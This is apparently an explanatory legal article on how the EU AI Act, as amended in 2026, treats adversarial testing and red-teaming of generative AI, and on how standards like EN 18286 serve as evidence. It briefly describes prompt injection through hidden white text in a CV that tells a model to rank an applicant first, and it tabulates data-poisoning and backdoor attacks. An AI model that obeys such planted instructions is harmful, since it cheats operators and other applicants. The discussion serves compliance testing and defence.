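# Red-teaming generative AI under the EU AI Act: what NIST, OWASP and other frameworks prove

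## The AI Act, red-teaming and voluntary frameworks: the background

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It requires the companies behind some generative AI products to test them. For the most capable models, this must include adversarial testing, which means testing with hostile inputs. The best-known form is red-teaming, in which people or programs attack an AI model or system to find harmful or insecure behaviour before others do. Many companies already red-team using voluntary guidance, much of it from NIST and OWASP. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a US Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. A company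 that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, unless an authority shows otherwise. No NIST or OWASP document gives a company this presumption of conformity. A company may still use such a document to plan its tests and include the results in its own evidence, which an authority will then judge for itself.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

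Red-teaming began as a military exercise. During the Cold War, American forces trained against simulated Soviet attacks, with a red team playing the Soviets and a blue team defending, according to *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the international law firm CMS. Computer security specialists later borrowed the method. A company hires people to attack its network as a real intruder would, and learns where its defences fail. European central banks have a common framework, TIBER-EU, for such exercises at financial institutions.

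An attacker can often manipulate a language model with ordinary sentences, without exploiting a flaw in the software. Testers therefore write prompts to draw out content the model should withhold, which according to CMS includes plagiarised text and pictures, personal data and harmful content. They may also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text the model will process so that it acts against the intent of its operator or user. For example, a job applicant could add a line of white text on a white page telling the model to rank the application first. Testers often report their results as an attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour.

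Companies also use other kinds of checks, and test reports do not always distinguish between them. For a tool that uses a language model to sort job applications, a benchmark tester would run a fixed set of applications through it and score the answers, so that later versions or rival products can be compared on the same set. A penetration tester would try to break into the software around the model, within limits the owner has set, perhaps through a badly configured server that exposes the applicants' files. An auditor would compare the company's records and procedures with a list of criteria, and might never prompt the model. A red team would look for any input that makes the tool misbehave, and would change its approach after each failed attempt.

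In practice these activities overlap. Some programs run the same stored list of attack prompts against every model they test, so they serve the purpose of red-teaming but are built much like a benchmark. The difference matters when the results are used as evidence. One successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but how much a series of failed attacks shows depends on how skilled and persistent the attackers were.

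### Models, systems and providers

The AI Act has separate rules for models and for systems. *Article 3* of the Act, published by the European Commission, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. A large language model is the usual example. The Commission explains in its published answers to common questions that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. A chatbot is therefore a system, and so is the application-sorting tool.

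The provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. Article 2 covers providers even if they are based outside the EU. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article as it now stands.

Suppose that a laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it, a software firm builds the sorting tool on that model, and a retailer uses the tool to hire staff. The laboratory is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of the system, and the Act also calls it a "downstream provider" because it integrates a model into a system. The retailer is a deployer, a professional user with lighter duties. The software firm does not take on the laboratory's duties by building on the model. If it modifies the model,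 Commission guidance of July 2025 makes it the provider of the modified version only in some cases (CMS, *General-purpose AI models*).

How much testing a provider must do depends largely on two legal labels, "systemic risk" for models and "high-risk" for systems. Systemic risk is large-scale risk, for instance to public health, public security or fundamental rights, that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Providers of models with this risk have extra duties. A system is high-risk if its purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, or if it is a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I or a safety component of one. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. Most AI products carry neither label. The Commission still cites an estimate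 from the time of its original proposal that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

### Who supervises what

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). National market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. They can inspect a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrections and impose penalties, as the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains. The European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for systems that EU institutions use.

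The AI Office supervises some systems instead, usually because of who made the model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 to set this rule. The AI Office alone supervises a system if the same provider, or companies in the same undertaking, developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. It also supervises systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. The shared-provider rule has exceptions, including AI in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The software firm in the example above therefore answers to a national authority for its sorting tool, but the AI Office would supervise an identical tool if the laboratory sold it on its own model.

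Many member states were slow to designate their national authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in March 2026 the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The Commission marked three of those eight as awaiting a final national decision.

Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states designate to carry out conformity assessments before products reach the market. A conformity assessment shows whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Each designation specifies the types of AI that the body may assess, and the amendment gave generative AI systems their own code for this purpose. Where the AI Office supervises a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for that assessment and entrusts the work to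 a notified body.

Often, though, no outsider takes part. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently require a notified body, according to recital 43 of the amendment. The provider of a recruitment tool, for example, assesses its own product. Its red-team results may stay inside the company until an authority asks for the file, which the provider must then use to persuade a reader who took no part in the tests.

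### The documents a provider will meet

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and its annexes are as binding as the rest of the text. Annex IV sets out what providers of high-risk systems must include in their technical documentation, the file of evidence they are required to keep. Annex XI does the same for providers of general-purpose models.

A harmonised standard is a technical document that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request in support of an EU law. Following it is voluntary, but a provider who does so gains the presumption of conformity for the requirements the standard covers, once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal.

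A code of practice is also voluntary, but companies sign its commitments. The important one here is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which model providers can use to show they meet their duties. The European Union stated in the 2026 amendment that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

A voluntary framework is guidance that any organisation may publish and anyone may adopt. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and OWASP's guides are examples. The AI Act gives them no special status, and the 2026 amendment names neither organisation.

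### The calendar after the 2026 amendment

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply in stages. The duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. The standards meant to show providers how to comply were late. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies that had accepted the Commission's request to write them, missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025, according to the timeline in the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026. Legislators gave this delay and the late arrival of national authorities as their reasons for moving the dates.

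The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to begin. It postponed the Annex III duties by sixteen months and the Annex I duties by twelve. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which does not match the official text.

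| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the model duties, with fines |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties extend to general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
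| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

Providers of new general-purpose models have had to comply with the model duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for the first year. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). As of December 2026, the testing duties for models with systemic risk are in force and backed by fines, while those for high-risk systems are still a year or more away.

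The high-risk duties apply to a system lawfully placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

The December 2026 ban also affects red-teaming, since a tester may need to find out whether a system can produce the forbidden material. Recital 13 of the amendment lists red-teaming to check compliance among the legitimate activities that the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent, where national law provides a defence for them.

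### The maximum fines

Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching its duties, including the duty to test. The Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider any commitments the provider made under a code of practice when setting the amount. A provider that refuses the Commission access to a model for evaluation faces the same maximum fine.

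Article 99(4) of the Act sets the same maximum fine for providers of high-risk systems, €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €2 billion in turnover could therefore owe up to €60 million, and a large company with less than €500 million could owe up to €15 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies somewhat above that size. The ceiling for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million is therefore €3 million. Article 101 has no such concession for model makers.

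Under Article 99(5), a system provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to an authority's request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The provider of a general-purpose model can be fined up to the full 3% of turnover for a misleading answer, so a flattering summary of red-team results could lead to as large a fine as doing no testing.

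## Which generative AI models and systems the Act requires to be tested

The AI Act expressly requires adversarial testing only from providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Providers of high-risk systems must also test their products. The Act lets them choose the method, but in practice many will have to include adversarial testing. Providers of other general-purpose models mainly have to document the testing they do. The Act doesn't require testing for most other generative products, including ordinary chatbots.

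Article 55 of the Act requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The common claim that the Act requires red-teaming of all generative AI is wrong. *EU AI Act Article 53*, a post by Gregorio von Hildebrand on the developer site DEV Community, makes a narrower version of this mistake by listing adversarial testing among the duties that Article 53 places on providers of general-purpose models. The words "red teaming" appear in Annex XI, in brackets, as an example of adversarial testing, but not in Articles 9, 15, 17, 53 or 55.

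| Product | Testing the Act requires | Main provisions | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Article 55, Annex XI | 2 August 2025 |
| Small open-weight model | No set tests; documentation of testing unless the model is free and open-source | Article 53, Annex XI | 2 August 2025 |
| Customer-service chatbot | None; users must know they are talking to a machine | Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
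| Recruitment tool built on someone else's model | Tests against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Articles 9, 15 and 17, Annex IV | 2 December 2027 |

### A frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, and will normally count as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The December 2024 version of the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the initial threshold for this category as 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) during training. Training on that scale then cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its impact is equivalent, for example because of its number of users or its access to tools.

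*Article 55* requires the provider to evaluate such a model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A protocol is a written test procedure, which might set out the attack methods, the number of attempts and the rule for counting an attempt as successful. A tool would be the software that sends the prompts or scores the answers. The Act defines neither word and names no qualifying protocol.

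"Standardised" cannot simply mean "covered by a harmonised standard", because Article 55(2) refers to harmonised standards separately and lets providers rely on a code of practice until one exists, while the duty to evaluate already applies. A strict reader could still insist on a published protocol that several organisations use, while a more lenient one would accept a company's own written procedure if the company follows it the same way each time.

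*Annex XI* gives the lenient reading some support because it allows for evaluations based on "available public evaluation protocols and tools or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies". But the annex covers technical documentation, so it is a weak basis for relaxing the duty itself. A provider that relies on private methods would be wise to record why no public protocol was suitable.

The protocols and tools must also reflect the state of the art, which changes as attackers find new methods. A fixed list of attack prompts from 2024 makes it easy to compare models, but developers may since have trained their models to refuse those prompts. Updating the list keeps the test current but makes new results harder to compare with old ones. A provider can manage this trade-off by revising its protocol at intervals and recording which version it used.

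Adversarial testing is part of the evaluation under Article 55, so the same conditions presumably apply to it. They are hard to apply to red-teaming because testers invent attacks as they go. A protocol could leave the attacks unscripted and still specify how long the testers have, how much access they get to the model and how they record each attempt.

The provider must carry out and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The examples of these risks in the *General FAQ* include easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and large-scale disinformation. A provider that tested only whether its model could be made to swear or recommend a rival's products would not meet this duty, however thorough the testing was.

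Recital 114 contains the main guidance on when models should be tested and by whom. It calls for evaluation "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and, as appropriate, for "internal or independent external testing". The law firm Mishcon de Reya prints the recital beside the article in *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties of their own, and Article 55 itself does not require providers to hire outside testers.

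A laboratory cannot wait until after launch to evaluate a model it intends to market, although Article 2(8) seems to allow this. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, that article excludes research, testing and development activity from the Act until a product reaches the market. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that many of the duties, including the one to assess systemic risk, concern the development phase of models intended for the market.

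Keeping a model in-house does not necessarily avoid the duty either. A provider that puts its model into service inside its own AI system counts as having placed the model on the market. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to these models. The provider must describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, metrics and results, and its method for identifying the model's limitations. It must also describe, "where applicable", the measures it took to conduct internal or external adversarial testing. The testing is mandatory despite that phrase, because Article 55 requires it for every model in the group. The same entry also covers fine-tuning, which some models never undergo. The entry does not mention a red team's findings, but they belong in the file because they are evaluation results.

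### A small open-weight model

Anyone can download the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model. Even a small one may count as a general-purpose model, since recital 98 uses a billion parameters as a rough indication. If a start-up releases a model with seven billion parameters, trained with far less computing power than the systemic-risk threshold, it has no duty to test the model adversarially.

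*Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including the "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation". They must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Section 1 of Annex XI sets the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". These include the data used for testing, where it came from and how the provider selected it, but not adversarial testing. The wording implies that some evaluation has taken place, but neither the article nor the annex prescribes a particular test.

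The start-up may not need this file. Article 53(2) removes the documentation duties for models under a free and open-source licence that allows people to use, modify and distribute them, provided the weights and information on the model's architecture and use are also published. Publishing the weights under a more restrictive licence is not enough. The start-up would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

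The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their providers have a practical reason to test before an open release, because they cannot recall downloaded copies and users can remove the safeguards.

### A customer-service chatbot

A software firm might build a chatbot on another company's model and sell it to shops, which use it to answer questions about deliveries and refunds. This is not a high-risk use. The European Commission (2025) says in its answers to common questions that a chatbot should tell people they are not communicating with a human. Deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video, need a label. Providers of generative systems must also mark their output as artificial. For systems on the market before 2 August 2026, the marking duty took effect on 2 December 2026.

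These are all transparency duties under Article 50, and none requires the firm to red-team the chatbot. The firm may have good commercial reasons to do so, such as checking whether customers can talk the chatbot into promising refunds. Any duty to test the underlying model remains with its provider.

If the model's provider sells the chatbot itself, it must comply with the rules for both models and systems. A frontier laboratory must therefore carry out adversarial testing of the model, but still only the transparency duties apply to the chatbot built on it.

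Image and video generators need more care because of the ban on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban can apply to a system that nobody designed for that purpose if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Under recital 12 of the 2026 amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output. The assessment takes into account foreseeable attempts to get around them. The ban does not expressly require testing, but a provider would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate without having tried to get around them.

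### A recruitment tool built on someone else's model

The firm that supplies the application-sorting tool described earlier must run the widest range of tests. As the provider of a high-risk system, it must meet all the requirements for such systems, even though it did not train the model.

Under *Article 9*, in the consolidated text published by the European Commission, the testing must help the firm choose the right measures against risk. It must also ensure that the tool performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. The firm can test at any point in development but must do so before the tool goes on the market. The testing may include tests in real-world conditions.

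Article 9 also requires the firm to evaluate risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines this as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a recruiter might ask the tool to guess which applicants will soon take parental leave. The tester would try such requests even though they involve no outside attacker.

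Article 9(8) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is the quantity the firm measures, such as the attack success rate, and the threshold is the level the system must meet. The firm must set both in advance, so it cannot choose a threshold to fit the results. The Act gives no figures and requires only that the remaining risk be acceptable, so a system need not withstand every attack.

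Suppose the firm decides that hidden instructions may change an applicant's ranking in at most 1% of attempts. If it makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, that is fairly good evidence that the tool meets this limit, because a tool with a true rate of 1% would have no successes in 300 attempts only about 5% of the time. Twenty attempts without a success would be very weak evidence, because the same tool would get that result about 82% of the time. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and resemble what real applicants would do, which the firm would have to justify.

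Open-ended red-teaming alone fits this rule poorly. It is useful because it finds weaknesses nobody thought to measure, so there may be no metric for them beforehand. The firm could first run an exploratory exercise and fix the weaknesses it finds, then define metrics for the ones that matter and measure the repaired tool against them.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers often use "robustness" for a model's resistance to both accidental and deliberate disturbances. Article 15 treats the two separately. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as a badly scanned CV, while paragraph 5 covers attacks by unauthorised third parties. A "robustness test" may therefore provide evidence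 for only one of these paragraphs.

The article lists five kinds of AI-specific vulnerability that security measures must address "where appropriate". The firm can test for only some of them without help from the lab that trained the model.

| Type in Article 15(5) | Example for the recruitment tool | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone plants false records in the hiring data used to tune the tool | The firm for its own data, the laboratory for the model's original training data |
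| Model poisoning | An attacker has hidden a trigger in a pre-trained component of the model | Mainly the laboratory |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | An applicant hides an instruction in a CV | The firm |
| Confidentiality attacks | An applicant's text makes the tool reveal details of other applicants | The firm, and the laboratory for data the model memorised in training |
| Model flaws | The model loses track of its operator's instructions in very long documents | Both |

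The list does not name prompt injection, but prompt injection fits the description of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Even if a lawyer disputed that, the first sentence of Article 15(5) would still cover an applicant who uses hidden text to change a ranking, because the applicant is trying to alter the system's output by exploiting a vulnerability.

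Articles 9 and 15 do not explicitly require red-teaming, but Article 9 requires testing to ensure compliance with Article 15, which requires resilience against attack. A provider could argue that its design makes some attacks impossible, for example because no outsider's text ever reaches the model. The recruitment firm cannot argue this, because strangers write the CVs. It will need some form of adversarial testing, but can use a human red team, an automated attack program or both. Article 15(2) does not specify common ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for them.

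Article 17(1)(d) requires the firm's quality management system to include test procedures for use before, during and after development, so a single round of tests before launch will not be enough. The firm must also specify how often it will run these procedures. For example, it could schedule new tests each time the laboratory updates the model.

The records go into the technical documentation. *Annex IV* requires a description of the test procedures and data, and the metrics used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. The firm must keep its test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" makes it hard to justify omitting an unfavourable report. The firm must also explain why its performance metrics are appropriate, describe its cybersecurity measures and record relevant changes to the system. Smaller companies may use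 a simplified form, which the Commission must provide.

### What the firm can get from the model's provider

The laboratory's test results cannot replace the firm's. If the model has systemic risk, the laboratory will have tested for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Those results do not show whether a line of white text in a CV moves an applicant up the ranking. That also depends on the firm's instructions to the model and on the software that reads the CVs, neither of which the laboratory has seen.

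The firm still needs information about parts of the model it cannot inspect. Under Article 53(1)(b), the laboratory must give system providers documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and comply with their own duties. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture, its input and output formats, and the data used for training, testing and validation, but not red-team results. The firm could argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without a summary of known weaknesses. The laboratory could answer that Article 53 also protects its trade secrets. The Article does not specify how much the laboratory may withhold.

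*Article 25* gives the firm a stronger claim. Paragraph 4 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The think-tank report *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026) already treated models as one of the components this paragraph covers. The 2026 amendment settled this by adding "AI model" to the text. It also made breaches subject to the same maximum fines as other failures by providers of high-risk systems.

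The two companies largely decide what the agreement contains. A sensible contract would give the firm the laboratory's findings on prompt injection, notice of model updates, and permission to send attack prompts without losing its account. A small firm may have little bargaining power against a large laboratory. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for contracts with suppliers.

Until the high-risk duties apply, the firm can rely only on Article 53(1)(b), which is already in force, and on whatever it negotiates.

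If the firm builds on the start-up's small open-weight model, it may receive no documentation under Article 53, but it can examine the weights directly and run as many attacks as it likes on its own computers. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source components from the written agreement unless they are general-purpose models. As written, the Act therefore requires the start-up to have an agreement with every company that puts its model into a high-risk system, even if the company only downloaded the files.

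If a shop starts using the customer-service chatbot to screen job applicants, it changes the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one, so it becomes the provider and takes on all the testing duties. Article 25(2) requires the chatbot's original provider to disclose known limitations and failure modes where relevant, and to give the shop "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The original provider doesn't have to do any of this if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

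## How standards and frameworks count as evidence of conformity

The software firm with the recruitment tool can use several kinds of document to show that it meets the Act's requirements, but only some give it a presumption of conformity. As of December 2026, the Commission appears to have cited only one standard under the AI Act, which covers quality management. No harmonised standard yet gives a provider the presumption that its system can withstand attack.

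### From a request to a citation

Since 1985, EU legislators have tended to limit product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards, according to an inquiry document from the European Ombudsman, the office that investigates complaints about EU institutions. The AI Act follows this pattern. For example, Article 15 requires resilience against attack, but a provider has to look to a standard to find out what that means in practice and how to check it.

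The Commission starts the process by sending the standards bodies a formal request that clarifies the legal requirements each standard should cover. It sent its request for high-risk AI systems to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 and updated it in June 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas the request covers. Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management are separate items, so a provider can't assume that a standard on one also covers another.

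A joint committee of the two bodies, called JTC 21, then writes the standards. Its members come from industry, academia and civil society, and join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers and point out problems, but do not draft the text. The draft then goes to a public enquiry for comments. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), the European Ombudsman reported asking the Commission in November to make this process more open. Outsiders have good reason to want this, since public authorities will have to presume conformity based on standards written by private organisations.

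A standard published by CEN and CENELEC has no special legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The Commission must first assess whether the text accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission adopts a decision and publishes the reference. It can also attach a restriction to the reference, in which case the restricted part gives no presumption of conformity.

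The first standard to complete these steps was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for providers of AI systems. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The European Parliamentary Research Service gives October, the month of the citation, as the month of publication, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July. A firm that followed the standard in September therefore could not claim a presumption of conformity until mid-October.

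On 21 October, the Parliament's researchers reported that EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard under the Act and that the others were still in development. No later citation has been found.

### What the presumption does to the burden of proof

The presumption of conformity comes from Article 40(1), whose current wording appears in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*. It applies to systems and models that conform to all or part of a cited standard, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The article does not require a certificate, so a provider that follows EN 18286 would have the same presumption with or without a private auditor's confirmation.

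Article 16 of the Act requires a provider to demonstrate that its high-risk system meets the requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Without a presumption of conformity, the burden of proof is on the provider. According to the Commission's FAQ, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof on public authorities". The provider can answer the request by showing that it followed the standard, and the authority must then find evidence that the system still falls short. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, writes in *AI standardisation* that the presumption also applies in liability cases.

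An authority may respond by finding that the provider never followed the standard, perhaps because staff signed off a test that nobody ran. It may accept that the provider followed the standard but show that the standard does not cover the disputed requirement. Or it may test the product and find that it fails to meet the requirement, even though the provider followed the standard in full.

That last case would be the hardest to decide. Suppose the Commission one day cites a standard that requires testers to try a fixed set of attacks, and the recruitment tool passes. An inspector then uses a newer technique and changes an applicant's ranking in 30 of 200 attempts. The firm would argue that Article 15 requires an appropriate level of security and that the standard defined that level. The inspector would answer that a tool strangers can manipulate 15% of the time is not secure at any sensible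 level. The inspector could win, because the presumption of conformity can be rebutted, and Article 79 of the Act lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard among the possible causes of non-compliance. If the standard is at fault, the Commission can restrict or withdraw its citation, which affects every provider that relied on it.

Under Article 82, an authority that finds a high-risk system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must require the company to address that risk, even if the system fully complies with the Act.

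### What EN 18286 covers

A quality management system is the set of written procedures, records and responsibilities a company uses to control its work. According to CEN-CENELEC, EN 18286 specifies how organisations that provide AI systems should define, implement and maintain one. The standard applies to every sector and is part of a wider set of standards, most of which are unfinished.

A harmonised standard has an annex, normally Annex ZA, that shows which provisions of the Act each clause covers. A company may benefit from following a clause with no match in that annex, but the clause gives no presumption of conformity. EN 18286 is intended to cover Article 17, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work that summarises the Commission's page on AI standards.

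Article 17 lists thirteen elements of a quality management system. They include procedures for controlling the AI system's design, testing it, managing data, reporting serious incidents and keeping records, as well as a framework that assigns responsibilities. The quality management system must also include the risk management that Article 9 requires. The Commission requested a separate standard on risk management, so a provider would be unwise to assume that EN 18286 also covers Article 9.

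A further difficulty is that Article 40(1), read literally, gives no presumption of conformity for Article 17, the only subject on which a cited standard exists. For high-risk systems, the presumption covers the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15), whereas Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's 2025 standardisation request likewise describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

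This is probably a drafting flaw rather than a deliberate limit. The Commission requested a standard on quality management and cited it in a decision on harmonised standards for high-risk systems. A paragraph that legislators added to Article 40 in July 2026 also refers to a presumption of conformity with "Chapter III, Sections 2 and 3", although it concerns standards that serve both the AI Act and other product laws. A provider can reasonably rely on EN 18286 for Article 17, but an opposing lawyer would have grounds to dispute this.

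Following EN 18286 does little to show whether an AI system can withstand attack, which is what a red team tests. Suppose the recruitment firm follows the standard perfectly. Its procedure calls for 300 prompt injection attempts after every model update and allows no more than 1% to succeed. The testers record 40 successes and send the report to the responsible manager, who signs and dates it. The quality system has worked as it should, and it has shown that the tool fails. If the firm sold the tool anyway, it could not use its presumption of conformity with Article 17 to answer a charge under Article 15.

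A good procedure also doesn't guarantee a demanding test. The firm could write a procedure in which one employee spends an afternoon each quarter typing in attacks from a list, and then follow it exactly. Its records would be in order, but they would show little about what a determined applicant could achieve.

Following the standard still makes a firm's test results more believable. An authority that reads a red-team report years later will want to know whether the testers chose their limit before they saw the results, which version of the tool they attacked and whether anyone deleted the bad runs. A firm with a working quality system can answer these questions from its records, but it needs separate evidence that the attacks were strong enough. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026) lists a draft cybersecurity standard on that subject, which CEN and CENELEC are preparing.

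Smaller firms may not need to follow all of EN 18286, because the July amendment lets all small and medium-sized enterprises set up their quality management system in a simplified way. The Act originally reserved this option for microenterprises.

### Other ways to obtain a presumption

If standards do not arrive, the Commission can write the technical rules itself, which the Act calls common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets out when it may adopt them. The Commission must first have requested a harmonised standard, and the standards bodies must have refused the request, missed the deadline, or produced a text that does not meet the request or does too little for fundamental rights. The Official Journal must also contain no reference to a standard covering the requirements in question, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period.

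Recital 121 of the Act calls common specifications an exceptional fallback. For high-risk systems, the standards bodies have missed their deadlines, so to adopt common specifications the Commission would mainly have to argue that no harmonised standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal soon. It cannot yet adopt them for general-purpose models, because as of October 2026 it had not requested any standards for those models.

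A common specification gives the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard but puts more pressure on a provider to follow it. A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard only has to meet the law some other way, whereas Article 41(5) requires one that does not follow a common specification to "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specification.

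Cybersecurity certification offers a narrower presumption of conformity. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a high-risk system gets this presumption if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, Regulation (EU) 2019/881, and the Official Journal contains a reference to the scheme. The presumption applies only to the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, and only to the extent that the certificate or statement covers them. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, calls it a "bounded" presumption and notes that other product laws use the same certification framework differently. If a certificate covered only the recruitment tool's login and data storage, the firm would get no presumption that the tool resists hidden instructions in CVs.

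The amount of testing required for a certificate depends on its assurance level. At the "basic" level, a scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products and issue a statement of conformity. At the "high" level, the Cybersecurity Act requires penetration testing to assess resistance to skilled attackers. Of these routes, this comes closest to requiring something like an independent red team, but it would help the recruitment firm only if the certifier's testers attacked the language model as well as the software around it.

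The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, offers another way to show conformity. It sets security requirements for hardware and software products with digital elements, such as routers, password managers and operating systems. A high-risk AI system covered by that law counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. Legislators added this rule to Article 42 of the AI Act in July 2026. It already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and according to recital 19 of the amendment, they repeated it only to make it more visible.

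The conditions on this route remove most of its apparent advantage, which is avoiding a separate assessment under Article 15 of the AI Act. The product and the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. The manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires. To sign this declaration for the recruitment tool, a firm therefore still needs evidence that the tool resists instructions hidden in a CV. The route does not cover accuracy or robustness against ordinary errors. A firm that sells the tool purely as an online service may not be able to use the route at all, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers remote processing mainly where it supports a function of a product.

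Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. The first, published on 18 November 2026, covers general principles for many kinds of product, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. As with EN 18286, publication alone does not create a presumption of conformity.

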